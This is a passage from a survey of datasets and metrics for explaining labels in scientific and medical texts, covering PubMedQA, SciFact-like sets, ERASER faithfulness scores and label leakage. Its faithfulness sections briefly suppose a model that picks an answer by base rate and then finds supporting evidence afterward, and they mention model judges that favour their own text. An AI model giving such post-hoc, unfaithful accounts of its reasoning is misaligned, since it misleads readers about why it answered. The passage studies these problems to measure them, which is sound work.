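DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020) hired 11 more doctors for *Evidence Inference 2.0*, which enlarged the dataset to 12,616 prompts from 3,346 articles. The checkers found the evidence accurate in 96.1% of cases when it came from the doctor who had written the prompt, but in only 88.8% when it came from a different doctor. The researchers think the second group was sometimes unsure what a prompt was comparing. e-SNLI's workers had a similar but worse problem when justifying labels they hadn't chosen.

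The snippets are also incomplete. In the new data, 48.4% of the prompts could be answered from the abstract alone, but 63% of the snippets came from elsewhere in the article. Many findings evidently appear in at least two places, and a snippet marks only one of them. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that researchers later collected complete evidence for only 125 items.

Some of the labels can also be predicted without any evidence. When DeYoung and colleagues gave a model only the prompts, it scored 0.51 out of 1, while a system that also searched the article scored 0.78. Guessing among the three labels would score about 0.33. The names of the treatments and the outcome presumably suggest the likely result, since a drug usually beats a placebo on what it was designed to treat.

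### NLI4CT: evidence in many lines

*NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses trial records from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov instead of journal articles. It has 2,400 statements about breast cancer trials, each of which either follows from a section of a record or contradicts it. The sections cover who could take part, the treatments, the results and the side effects. Two in five statements compare two trials.

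The registry presents its data as separate lines, which makes evidence easy to mark. On average, a statement needs 7.74 of the 21.67 lines in its section as evidence. Some of these lines supply numbers for arithmetic. For example, checking a statement about heart problems may require adding up every kind of cardiac event in a group of patients and comparing the total with another number. The evidence list includes the numbers to add but not their total.

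Jullien and colleagues also had to handle statements that are true because of what a record lacks. For example, no single line can show that a trial had no placebo arm. They counted the full section as evidence, since a person would have to read all of it to be sure. This is more honest than marking an arbitrary line, but it doesn't save the reader any work.

Four experts wrote the statements, but one of them wrote most, so a model could learn that person's habits along with the task. The contradictions are rewritten versions of the true statements, as in SciFact. When three volunteers relabelled 100 of the test statements, they agreed with the dataset 85% of the time on average. With only two labels, that leaves considerable room for error, either in the dataset or among the volunteers.

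### Ecology

Nearly all of these datasets are biomedical, but INAS comes from invasion biology, the study of species that spread outside their native range. It contains the titles and abstracts of 954 papers. According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2024), the labels are the hypotheses that a paper addresses, out of ten that are common in the field. Researchers later marked the relevant passages in 750 of the abstracts. Some papers address several hypotheses, and each hypothesis needs its own highlights because a single set for the whole abstract could not show which words go with which label.

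For full papers, the same two researchers used explanations that experts had already produced for another purpose. The International Union for Conservation of Nature publishes assessments in which scientists rate the harm an invasive species does, from "minimal" to "massive", and quote sentences from the literature to justify the rating. In *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) turned these assessments into a dataset called EICAT, after the rating scheme.

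The assessments cited about 800 publications, but the researchers obtained usable text for only 436. The quoted sentences often didn't match the text exactly, because the versions differed or the conversion from PDF had garbled them. The researchers therefore used a program to accept sentences with mostly the same words in the same order, and a language model to judge borderline cases. The dataset has 2,247 evidence sentences, 21 more than the scientists had quoted, partly because the conversion had split some sentences in two. The ratings also depend on information that the quoted sentences don't contain. Brinner and Zarrieß suspect that assessors rely on their knowledge of the field and on a shared understanding of the categories that the official definitions don't fully convey.

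### Health claims outside the research literature

PubHealth has 11,832 claims, more than any of the research datasets except Evidence Inference, because journalists had already written its explanations. The researchers gathered claims about public health from fact-checking and news websites, along with the journalists' justifications. The labels are "true", "false", "mixture" and "unproven". The explanations are written for lay readers and, unlike a highlight in a single abstract, can combine several sources. But because they are journalism, a reader who wants to check one has to go back to the research behind it.

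HealthFC has only 750 claims, in German and English, but medical experts judged each one against systematic reviews and clinical trials.

### Exam questions

Exams are another source of ready-made explanations. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 multiple-choice questions of the kind Indian doctors face when they apply for specialist training. Most come from mock tests on websites and in books, but the questions in the test set come from real exams. The explanations average 66 words or word fragments, and the longest has more than 3,000.

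MedMCQA is impressively large, but nobody seems to have checked whether its explanations are right. Pal and colleagues report removing duplicates, questions with missing options and questions that depend on an image, and correcting spelling and grammar with Grammarly. These steps would not catch a fluent explanation that contains a medical mistake or argues for the wrong option. In *CasiMedicos-Arg*, Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues (2024) note that other researchers consider the long answers in several popular medical question sets, including MedMCQA and PubMedQA, unsuitable as a standard for judging language models, because doctors did not write them for that purpose.

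CasiMedicos-Arg is much smaller and much better documented. Every year Spain's health ministry publishes the exam for doctors who want to train as specialists, and volunteer doctors post commentaries that discuss the correct option and often the incorrect ones. The dataset has 558 clinical cases with these commentaries, in Spanish and translated into English, French and Italian. Sviridova and colleagues divided the commentaries into claims and premises and marked which ones support or attack others. They counted only observations about the patient as premises and treated general medical knowledge as claims, which helps explain why the dataset has more claims (5,021) than premises (2,313).

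In one case, a mother brings in her three-year-old daughter, whose breasts have begun to develop. The correct option is to examine the girl again every few months. In the commentary, the doctor notes that her bones match her age, which is evidence against early puberty, and rules out the other options one by one. For example, a biopsy would require warning signs, and hormone treatment is for a condition she doesn't appear to have. The doctor also criticizes the question for giving no hormone levels and for the ambiguous phrase "a small uterus", which the doctor has to assume means a child's uterus. A highlight could not record that the text is unclear, and knowing this would help a reader decide how much to trust the answer.

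The doctors who wrote the explanations may have been defending an answer they already knew, because the ministry publishes the correct answers with the exams. Sviridova and colleagues also left out 64 of the original 622 cases. Some had no explanation, and others asked which diagnosis or treatment was wrong, so the doctor argued against the option marked "correct".

WorldTree's school science questions are far simpler than SciFact's claims, but its chains of facts include background knowledge that SciFact's highlights omit. For example, a WorldTree explanation may include "Water is a kind of liquid"; the equivalent in SciFact would be "*Drosophila* is a kind of fruit fly". According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, a second version of WorldTree has explanations for 5,100 questions, up from 1,680. Two other school science datasets, QASC and eQASC, share 9,980 questions. QASC gives one pair of facts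 for each question, while eQASC gives about ten candidate pairs, including invalid ones, that a program found and crowd workers judged. Few datasets provide such examples of bad explanations. However, none of these school science datasets requires interpreting a research result.

| Dataset | What receives a label | Labels | Form of explanation | Source of explanations | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
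| SciFact | a claim and an abstract | supports, refutes, no information | sentences | students and experts | 1,409 claims |
| Evidence Inference 2.0 | a comparison in a trial report | increase, decrease, no significant difference | text snippets | doctors | 12,616 prompts |
| NLI4CT | a statement about trial records | entailment, contradiction | lines of the record | 4 experts | 2,400 statements |
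| INAS | an abstract | 10 hypotheses | text spans | annotators | 954 abstracts, 750 with spans |
| EICAT | a full paper | 5 levels of harm, or too little data | sentences | scientists' published assessments | 436 papers |
| PubHealth | a health claim | true, false, mixture, unproven | free text | journalists | 11,832 claims |
| MedMCQA | an exam question | answer options | free text | websites and books | 193,155 questions |
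| CasiMedicos-Arg | a clinical case | answer options | free text with marked arguments | volunteer doctors | 558 cases |
| WorldTree, version 2 | a school science question | answer options | chain of facts | experts | 5,100 questions |

### Why there are so few

MedMCQA, by far the largest dataset in the table, reuses existing explanations. Datasets with new explanations of research texts are smaller because they needed annotators who understood those texts. e-SNLI, which any careful reader of English could annotate, is about 45 times the size of Evidence Inference and 400 times the size of SciFact. Jullien and colleagues estimate that NLI4CT took about 260 hours of work, or six and a half minutes per statement. At that rate, a dataset as large as e-SNLI would take one expert about 30 years of full-time work.

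Long papers are also harder to annotate. The trial reports in Evidence Inference average about 4,200 words. Wadden and colleagues restricted SciFact to abstracts partly because of an earlier attempt to annotate full papers. Experts in that project searched 20 papers for the passages that other papers were citing, and their agreement was only 21.7%.

Abstracts are easier to work with than full papers, but they leave out a lot. In the first version of Evidence Inference, only 40.5% of the evidence came from the abstract, even though the annotation software showed the doctors the abstract first. SciFact's annotators found evidence in 63% of the abstracts they read. For many of the others, the evidence is probably later in the paper, since a scientist had cited the paper for that point. "No information" in SciFact therefore often means only that the abstract omits the evidence. A classifier that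 learns to predict this label correctly would be a poor guide to whether the full paper supports the claim.

### Tables and figures

Much of the evidence in a paper is in tables and graphs, but most of the datasets above have no way of marking a cell or a curve. Several newer datasets test models on whether a table or figure supports a claim. *SciVer* (2025) has models check claims against text, tables and charts together, as a reader of a paper would. But experts wrote its 3,000 claims for the dataset, and all the claims are about computer science papers.

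In most of these datasets, the false claims are again altered versions of true ones. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) alters the evidence instead. Its claims are sentences that refer to a table or figure, taken from 180 papers in machine learning, natural language processing and medicine. If the table or figure supported the claim, an annotator edited the table or figure until it no longer did, for example by changing a number or swapping two names in a graph's legend. Each claim appears with both labels in the scientists' original words, so a model cannot infer the label from the wording.

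This also produces a kind of highlight, although nobody marked one. The two versions often differ in a single cell or legend entry, and the difference shows a detail the claim depends on, though there may be others. For example, an annotator can refute a claim that one method beats three others by changing any one of the four scores, and the edit doesn't show that the claim also depends on the other three.

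The annotators were 11 researchers and graduate students in machine learning and language processing, yet 29% of the items come from medical papers. They could skip claims they didn't understand, which reduces guessing but probably favours easier claims. They also set aside claims that depend on opinion, such as whether a margin is "large", although reviewers of scientific papers often argue about such claims.

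In late 2026, 14 teams entered a competition on the dataset, which corrections had reduced to 1,633 items. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* that the best systems judged both versions of the evidence correctly for 98.1% of the claims. But the top six all relied on the versions coming in pairs, mostly by comparing them and giving them opposite labels. The best system that judged each version separately scored 73.8%. Without the comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two models from earlier in the year, scored 74.4% and 70.2% on the validation data. The method that removed the cues from the claims had created a new shortcut in the evidence. This shortcut is useless in practice because a reviewer has only one table and no altered copy to compare it with.

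Ho and colleagues intend to hide the pairing next time. They also want to add physics and materials science, more finely graded labels, evidence such as equations and medical scans, and claims about other papers, which a reader can check only by finding and reading those papers. Their plans don't include written explanations. They say that people can spot most of the altered evidence fairly easily, and that nobody knows how common such mismatches are in real papers.

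## Can a long answer explain a short one?

Expert explanations are expensive, but many medical abstracts end with a conclusion that resembles one and costs nothing to collect. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) used these conclusions to build the *PubMedQA* dataset. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, and found about 760,000 articles whose title is a question. About 120,000 of these have an abstract divided into parts such as methods, results and conclusions. In the dataset, the title is the question, the abstract without its conclusion is the context, and the conclusion is the long answer. The label is "yes", "no" or "maybe".

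About half of the question titles can't be answered with "yes", "no" or "maybe", for example "Otolaryngology externships and the match: Productive or futile?" Two medical students labelled 1,000 of the rest, 55.2% of them "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". Another 61,200 questions have no label. A program made a further 211,300 by turning titles that are statements into questions. It answered "no" if the statement contained a negation and "yes" otherwise, so 92.8% of these questions have the answer "yes".

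### A conclusion is not a reason

One labelled item asks about statins, which lower cholesterol, and atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heartbeat that often follows heart surgery:

- **Question:** Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?
- **From the results:** AF occurred in 16% of the statin group and 33% of the other patients (p = 0.005).
- **Long answer:** The study indicated that "preoperative statin therapy seems to reduce AF development after CABG" (the operation in the question).
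- **Label:** yes

The long answer is the question turned into a statement, with "seems to" added. Someone who doubts the label learns from it only that the researchers would have chosen the same one. The reason for the label is in the results, where atrial fibrillation was about half as common among patients who took statins. A difference at least that large would turn up by chance only about once in 200 studies if statins had no effect. A doubter can question this evidence, for example by asking whether the statin patients were healthier to begin with.

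Like "usually" in the race-dog explanation, "seems to" expresses a doubt that is missing from the label, but it doesn't show where the doubt comes from.

The conclusion can arguably still count as a reason, because the people who ran a study are well placed to interpret it. This argument works if the question is what the study found, and the labelling rules come close to defining the question that way. Jin and colleagues told the annotators to answer "yes" if the paper's experiments and results supported that answer, even though no treatment works for everyone. But a reader who wants to check a label usually wants to know whether the researchers were right, and the researchers' own conclusion can't settle that.

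Conclusions explain some labels better than others. "Maybe" applies when the answer is yes under some conditions and no under others, as when a drug helps with two diseases but not a third. A conclusion that names the diseases explains why the label is "maybe." Conclusions also help when the results are bare numbers, as in 21% of the 200 items that Jin and colleagues examined. One abstract gives death rates of 12.4% for patients under 70 and 22% for older patients without comparing them in words. The conclusion can supply the interpretation, but the reader still needs the numbers to check it.

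### Label leakage

The first annotator saw the question, the context and the conclusion, a setting Jin and colleagues call "reasoning-free". The second saw only the question and the context, which they call "reasoning-required". On the 500 questions of the test set, the first chose the right label 90.4% of the time and the second 78.0%.

The difference is a rough measure of label leakage, because the conclusion let the first annotator copy the label without following any reasoning. That annotator only had to recognise that "seems to reduce" means "yes", while the second had to infer the same answer from the figures 16% and 33%. Models also do better with the conclusion. BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical articles, scored 80.8% when it read the conclusions and 66.9% when it read the rest of the abstract, after otherwise similar training.

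A good reason also makes the label easier to predict, so predictability alone doesn't prove leakage. A reader can also infer "yes" from the figures 16% and 33%, but only by comparing them and knowing that the lower one belongs to the statin group. So a jump in accuracy is hard to interpret when researchers feed explanations to a classifier.

Much of the leakage in e-SNLI comes from stock phrases that belong to one label, but PubMedQA's conclusions leak the answer without such phrases. A simple model that relied on word counts scored 54.4% when given the conclusions, slightly worse than answering "yes" every time. The same conclusion can mean "yes" to one question and "no" to another, so a model has to relate the conclusion to the question.

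Removing the conclusion doesn't remove all the leakage, so the "reasoning-required" setting often requires less reasoning than its name implies. In 75.5% of the items that Jin and colleagues examined, the context describes the numbers in words. For example, the statin abstract reports that AF was "significantly lower" in the statin group, and a model can match "lower" with "reduce" without using the figures.

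Some of the gap between the annotators may also reflect a difference in skill, since only one person worked in each setting. The way the students settled the correct labels also matters. Any answer they both chose became the label. They discussed the questions they answered differently, and dropped those on which they could not agree. Jin and colleagues then scored both students against these labels. Assuming that each discussion ended with one of the two original answers, the students disagreed on 31.6% of the test questions, and the one who had read the conclusion prevailed in about 70% of those cases. That student may have been right more often, but the procedure favours the researchers' own conclusion and counts an annotator who reasonably drew a different lesson from the results as wrong.

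### Learning to predict the conclusion's words

At test time the conclusion has to stay hidden, but a model can still learn from it during training. Jin and colleagues gave their models a second task alongside choosing the label, which was to predict which words occur in the conclusion. Training minimises the combined error on both tasks:

L = L_QA + β L_BoW

L_QA is the error on the label, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The weight β sets how much the second task counts. "BoW" stands for "bag of words", a list of the words in a text that ignores their order. The error on this task is

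L_BoW = −(1/N) Σᵢ [bᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − bᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where N is the number of words in the vocabulary, bᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the conclusion and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to its occurring. For the statin abstract, the model should give high probabilities to words such as "statin", "therapy" and "reduce", and low ones to nearly everything else. The model makes both predictions from the same internal summary of the question and context, so the hope is that learning to anticipate the conclusion improves the summary and, with it, the choice of label.

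The statin item shows why this could not help much. The question already contains "preoperative", "reduce" and "after", so the model can predict much of the conclusion without reading the results. If the study had found no benefit, the conclusion might have differed only by a word such as "not", which would be one term among the thousands in the sum. The figures 16% and 33% don't appear in the conclusion, so nothing in the task directs the model to them.

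Jin and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of model, each with five training schedules, and measured both accuracy and a score that weights the three labels equally. They report that 28 of the 40 results improved, although their table shows 27. The best model, BioBERT, improved from 67.66% to 68.08%.

That 0.42-point rise is about two of the 500 test questions. On a test set of this size, an accuracy near 68% has a margin of error of about four points either way from chance alone. The margin for the difference between two models that answer the same questions is usually smaller, but Jin and colleagues report no significance test, so the best model's improvement is weak evidence by itself.

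The count across all models is better evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because the 40 results are far from independent. All the models answered the same 500 questions, and each model's two scores come from the same predictions. If the results were independent and the second task made no difference, 27 or more improvements would occur about 2% of the time. For accuracy alone, 15 of 20 results improved. The effect was probably real but very small, at least for models of that period. Jin and colleagues suggested that having a model write the whole conclusion would be harder but more informative.

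The conclusions were more useful for labelling data. Jin and colleagues trained a version of BioBERT to read them and had it label the 61,200 unlabelled questions. They kept its most confident answers, in the same proportions of "yes", "no" and "maybe" as in the labelled data, and used them to train a second model that saw only the contexts. This raised accuracy from 57.0% to 66.1%, more than 20 times the gain from predicting words. The method works because the conclusions leak the label, which is a fault in an explanation but helps when labelling many texts automatically.

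(Training on the artificial questions instead gave a similar gain, and using both sources gave 67.7%, so the two gains largely overlap.)

### PubMedQA scores in 2025 and 2026

Models overtook the student who worked without the conclusions long ago. GPT-4 leads the official PubMedQA leaderboard, which covers the setting without conclusions, with a score of 82.0% from November 2023. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from April 2024, but other publications report later results. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 82.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is one more correct answer than GPT-4 had over two years earlier.

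Models' general medical ability improved in the meantime, and the same report gives Gemini 3 Pro 95.1% on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. A more likely explanation for the plateau is that some of PubMedQA's labels do not follow from the contexts. Jin and colleagues estimated that as few as 1% of the labels might be wrong because both students had made the same mistake. They treated the students' mistakes as independent, but a confusing abstract is likely to mislead both. They also left out questions on which the label matches the conclusion but the rest of the abstract supports another answer, so that a model loses marks for reading the abstract well.

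Some reported scores are higher, but it is hard to tell what they measure. *MedBioRAG* (2025) describes a system that combines additional training with a literature search and scores 85%. Searching adds another way for answers to leak, because PubMed contains the article each question came from, along with its conclusion. Zhang, Liu and Murai (2026) restricted the search in *PubMed Reasoner* to the dataset's range of publication years, which would not by itself exclude those articles. Their system scored 78.3%, so it can't have copied many conclusions successfully. They present this as a gain of 3.1 points over GPT-4o, but the 75.2% they cite from the leaderboard is the older GPT-4's score.

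*DocTalk* (2026) reports about 93% accuracy for two small models before the additional training being tested. Its test set contains only "yes" and "no" questions, and 92.8% of the answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would do almost as well. PubMedQA's artificial questions have the same proportion, so the test probably used those. This score can't be compared with the 82% on the labelled questions.

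The artificial questions are also of poor quality. In *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from several medical datasets and criticised PubMedQA questions such as "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?" No journal would print that as a title, so the program probably generated it, apparently by treating "a critical analysis" as the subject of a sentence.

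### Datasets that tie answers to evidence

PubMedQA has no annotation to show a model or a reader that the sentence about 16% and 33% supports the answer. Three other datasets do mark the evidence behind an answer, but only some of them have a label to explain.

BioASQ comes closest to providing what PubMedQA lacks. According to Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) in *PeerQA*, biomedical experts write the questions and answers and link the answers to sentences in PubMed abstracts. The dataset includes both yes/no and free-form answers. The experts don't have a particular paper in mind, so the evidence can come from several. But it always comes from abstracts, and the most convenient sentence to link in an abstract is often its conclusion. A link to that sentence would only give the reader another statement of the answer.

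QASPER covers full papers in natural language processing. Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, had 25 people write questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract. Another 51 people then read the papers, wrote concise answers and selected the smallest set of paragraphs, tables or figures that contained the answer. One question asks whether a system's architecture remains differentiable everywhere after a certain layer is added. The answer is "yes", so the explanation has to come from the evidence. Only 13.9% of the answers are yes/no. The written answers, which average about 15 words, are for questions that have no label, such as which datasets a paper used.

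When the same information appeared in the text and in a table, QASPER's annotators had to select the text as evidence. This makes the evidence easier for a language model to read, but it can favour a sentence that describes a result over the numbers themselves. Annotators also had no evidence to select for 3% of the answerable questions, where the answer is "no" because the paper never mentions the thing in question.

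The annotators agreed more about where an answer was than about how to word it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 71.6 for the evidence they marked and 60.9 for the words of their answers. The two scores measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that marked evidence is easier to score than free text. Dasigi and colleagues checked the answers to 100 questions themselves and found that about a quarter of the answers were wrong, though nearly every question had at least one correct answer.

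PeerQA takes its questions from peer reviews. A language model reworded the questions so that they made sense outside the review, and the papers' authors highlighted the relevant passages and wrote an answer. Authors know their papers best, but they also have an interest in showing that their paper answers its critics. The main problem was getting authors to take part. Baumgärtner and colleagues gathered 12,546 suitable questions but obtained annotations for only 579, of which 267 have both a written answer and evidence. On average, 3.8 sentences count as evidence for a question, and in 30% of cases they are not next to each other, so a reader would struggle to find them all without help.

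| Dataset | Questions | Short answer | Longer answer | Marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 1,000 with expert labels | yes, no, maybe | the abstract's conclusion | none |
| BioASQ | 4,615 | yes or no, for some questions | written by experts | sentences in abstracts |
| QASPER | 5,049 | yes or no, for 13.9% of answers | short text, for other questions | paragraphs, tables, figures |
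| PeerQA | 579 | none, except whether the paper answers the question | written by the paper's authors | sentences in the paper |

### When a long answer explains a label

A long answer explains a label if it gives evidence for the label, says where to find it, and does more than reword the label. The statin conclusion does none of these things. A better long answer would be: "Yes. According to the results section, atrial fibrillation occurred in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who did not (p = 0.005)."

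One way to test whether a long answer gives grounds for the short one is to delete the verdict and see whether a reader can still work out the label. The two percentages are enough to do this without the "Yes", but almost nothing remains of the original conclusion once its verdict is deleted. This test is stricter than checking whether a classifier can predict the label from the long answer, which the original conclusion would pass easily.

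The reference to the results section matters because the grounds a model gives can be false. A model could write "6% versus 33%" as fluently as the correct figures, and a reader without the reference would have to search the article to notice the error. A reference's usefulness depends on the passage it leads to, so one that leads to the abstract's conclusion adds little. The same applies to the citations that systems such as PubMed Reasoner attach to their answers.

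Some readers need more spelled out than others, as with the thick-bark question in WorldTree. Someone who has never seen a p-value also needs to be told that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For that reader, the conclusion's plain wording may be a useful addition to the numbers, but it can't replace them.

An answer that meets all these conditions can still be unfaithful. A model could choose "yes" because it is the most common answer in PubMedQA, and find the percentages afterward.

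## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

Comparing a model's explanation with a person's measures plausibility. A model that guesses "yes" and looks up the percentages afterwards can give the same explanation as a careful doctor, so it would score perfectly on this comparison. To detect the guess, researchers have to test the model itself, for instance by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes too. Such tests are attempts to measure faithfulness.

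### Agreement with human highlights

The usual score for highlights is token F1, where a token is a word or part of a word. It combines precision (P), the share of the model's marked words that the annotator also marked, with recall (R), the share of the annotator's words that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Take the review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to "waste any more words on it". Suppose the annotator marked only the first phrase, which is enough to justify the label "negative". Two imaginary models would score as follows:

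| Words the model marks | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "horrendous" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "extraordinarily horrendous" and "waste any more words on it" | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The second model found all the evidence but gets the lower score, because its six extra words count as errors, just as six irrelevant words would.

In the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues also score whole spans. A model's span matches a human one if the words they share make up more than half of the words in the two spans combined. The overlap for "horrendous" is one word out of two, which is exactly half, so the first model scores 0. One of the second model's two spans is a perfect match, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The two scores rank the models in opposite orders.

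The real remedy is to have annotators highlight all the evidence, as DeYoung and colleagues did for ERASER's film review test set and part of the test data for two other datasets. Even then, a perfect score is unrealistic because annotators disagree. Individual annotators had an average F1 against the majority's highlights of 0.80 for e-SNLI and 0.62 for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Each majority included the annotator's own vote, so two people working separately would probably agree less.

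A score also means little without a comparison with chance. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave five language models the correct label and asked them to pick a specified number of words that justify it. On FEVER, randomly chosen words had an F1 of 34 out of 100. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of the models, at 43, but Llama 3 scored 29 and Mistral 26, both below the random baseline. One possible reason is that FEVER's highlights include small words such as "on", which the models tended to skip.

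For this reason Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, prefer Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a study since updated with newer models, they compared human highlights with those from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The texts were film reviews, news articles with possible signs of forced labour, and Wikipedia passages that might support or refute claims about the climate.

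| Task | Agreement between models and people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Film reviews in English | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Agreement was higher where a few words are enough to identify the answer. Articles about overtime mention "hours" and "day", whereas a reader has to infer that someone abused a worker's vulnerability. Scores for climate claims were low partly because people's agreement with each other was only 0.36. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, gives no period or place, and one passage offered as evidence mentions bears but not polar bears.

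Brandl and Eberle calculated agreement only for texts that the model had labelled correctly, and Fayyaz and colleagues used the correct label. Neither comparison therefore shows what models highlight in support of a mistake, which is when a reader most needs informative highlights.

Agreement with people is also a poor guide to how well a model does its task. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests on CoS-E, a system that answered 34% of the questions correctly had a token F1 of 0.52, while one that answered 48% correctly had a token F1 of 0.33.

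### A joint score for label and evidence

SciFact links the score for evidence to the label. Its abstract-level score requires only the right label. *MULTIVERS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) describes a sentence-level score that gives credit for a sentence only if the annotators marked it and the model also chose the right label for the abstract. A model that finds the sentence about the life span of *Drosophila* but wrongly concludes that it refutes the claim about rapamycin earns nothing for the sentence.

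This condition matters because finding the evidence can be easy. Wadden and colleagues tried a program that picks the sentence most similar to the claim, without determining whether it supports or refutes the claim. In SciFact, the program picked a marked sentence 49.4% of the time.

A model can still get a perfect score without having relied on the sentences it returns. Wadden and colleagues' own system, MultiVerS, reads the full abstract, chooses a label, and then selects which sentences to return. If it has chosen "supports" or "refutes" and no sentence passes its threshold, it returns the best candidate anyway. Reading the full abstract first lets the system use context that a single sentence may lack. For example, one abstract reports "no supporting evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen", and only the surrounding text shows that this is about COVID-19. A system that labels the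 claim from isolated sentences would miss this. But using that context also means that the label depends on more than the returned sentences.

### Comparing written explanations

e-SNLI showed that two good explanations can have little wording in common, which makes BLEU and similar scores unreliable. For the race-dog pair, "Dogs race at stadiums, and nobody's home has one" is a good reason but shares only the word "race" with the human explanation. A wrong explanation can also share most of its wording with a good one, which is just as serious a problem. "A race track is usually in someone's yard" contains eight of the human explanation's nine words, in the same order, and means the opposite.

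Researchers therefore often ask people to rate explanations, usually on a small sample because of the cost. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object that most of these studies don't account for what the raters know. A lay reader may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor would notice that the reasoning is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want comparisons with human explanations to allow for more than one valid explanation.

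A language model can rate explanations more cheaply than people can, but it has its own biases. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that models favour text they generated. They also cite a study by Palta and colleagues in which written arguments swayed both models and people. A high rating from a person or a model is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

### Deleting the highlight

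ERASER's scores for faithfulness test the model directly. Let x be the input, r the highlight and j the label the model predicted. The model gives this label the probability m(x)ⱼ when it reads the full input, m(x∖r)ⱼ when it reads the input without the highlight, and m(r)ⱼ when it reads only the highlight. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Both scores are drops in probability, but a good highlight has a high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency. If the model needed the highlighted words, deleting them should make it much less confident, and keeping only those words should make little difference. (Carton and colleagues reversed and rescaled the sufficiency score, so in their results a high figure is good.)

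Here are invented numbers for a classifier that labels the race-dog pair a contradiction:

| Highlight | Full text | Highlight deleted | Highlight alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "track", "yard" | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| "white", "runs" | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

By both measures, "track" and "yard" are the more faithful highlight for this classifier. Another classifier might give the opposite result. Because j is the predicted label, the test also works when the prediction is wrong.

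Some methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a few. To test these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the resulting drops in the predicted probability. The methods they compared on film reviews included attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each word, and LIME, which alters the text many times and records how the output changes. The words with the highest attention weights agreed better with human highlights, scoring 0.42 to LIME's 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But deleting them lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.13, compared with 0.19 for LIME's words. Attention weights therefore did better on plausibility and LIME did better on faithfulness, although the faithfulness test suits LIME, which finds its words by altering the text in much the same way.

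### Text unlike anything in training

Without its highlighted words, the race-dog pair reads "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the" and "A white race dog runs around his". With only the highlighted words, it reads "track yard". Few texts in a model's training data look like either. If the model becomes less confident when the highlighted words are removed, the cause may be the missing evidence or the broken text, and the formula cannot distinguish between them.

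Deleting random words gives some idea of how much the damage to the text contributes. On e-SNLI, it lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.08 on average in DeYoung and colleagues' tests, while deleting LIME's words lowered it by 0.44. Damage alone can hardly explain a difference that large. The sufficiency scores are harder to interpret. Keeping only LIME's words still lowered the probability by 0.39, and keeping only the words with the highest attention weights lowered it by 0.58, more than keeping random words did (0.49).

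The test can also fail when a language model has had no training on the task. Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the input and found that Mistral and Llama 2 changed less than 2% of their answers on e-SNLI and FEVER. Llama 2 answered "entailment" to more than 80% of the e-SNLI pairs, whatever they contained. No highlight could score well on such a model. The low scores correctly reflect that none of the words mattered, but they can't be used to distinguish a good method of explanation from a bad one.

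Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained the models on each task and repeated the test. The table shows how often masking changed the label on e-SNLI:

| Words masked | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model named as its reasons | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Random words | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Words with the largest gradients | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| Human highlights | 50% | 50% | 51% |
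| The whole input | 69% | 57% | 81% |

Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. The words that two of the three models named mattered less than random words. Part of the reason may be that the models sometimes named the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text, which left fewer to mask.

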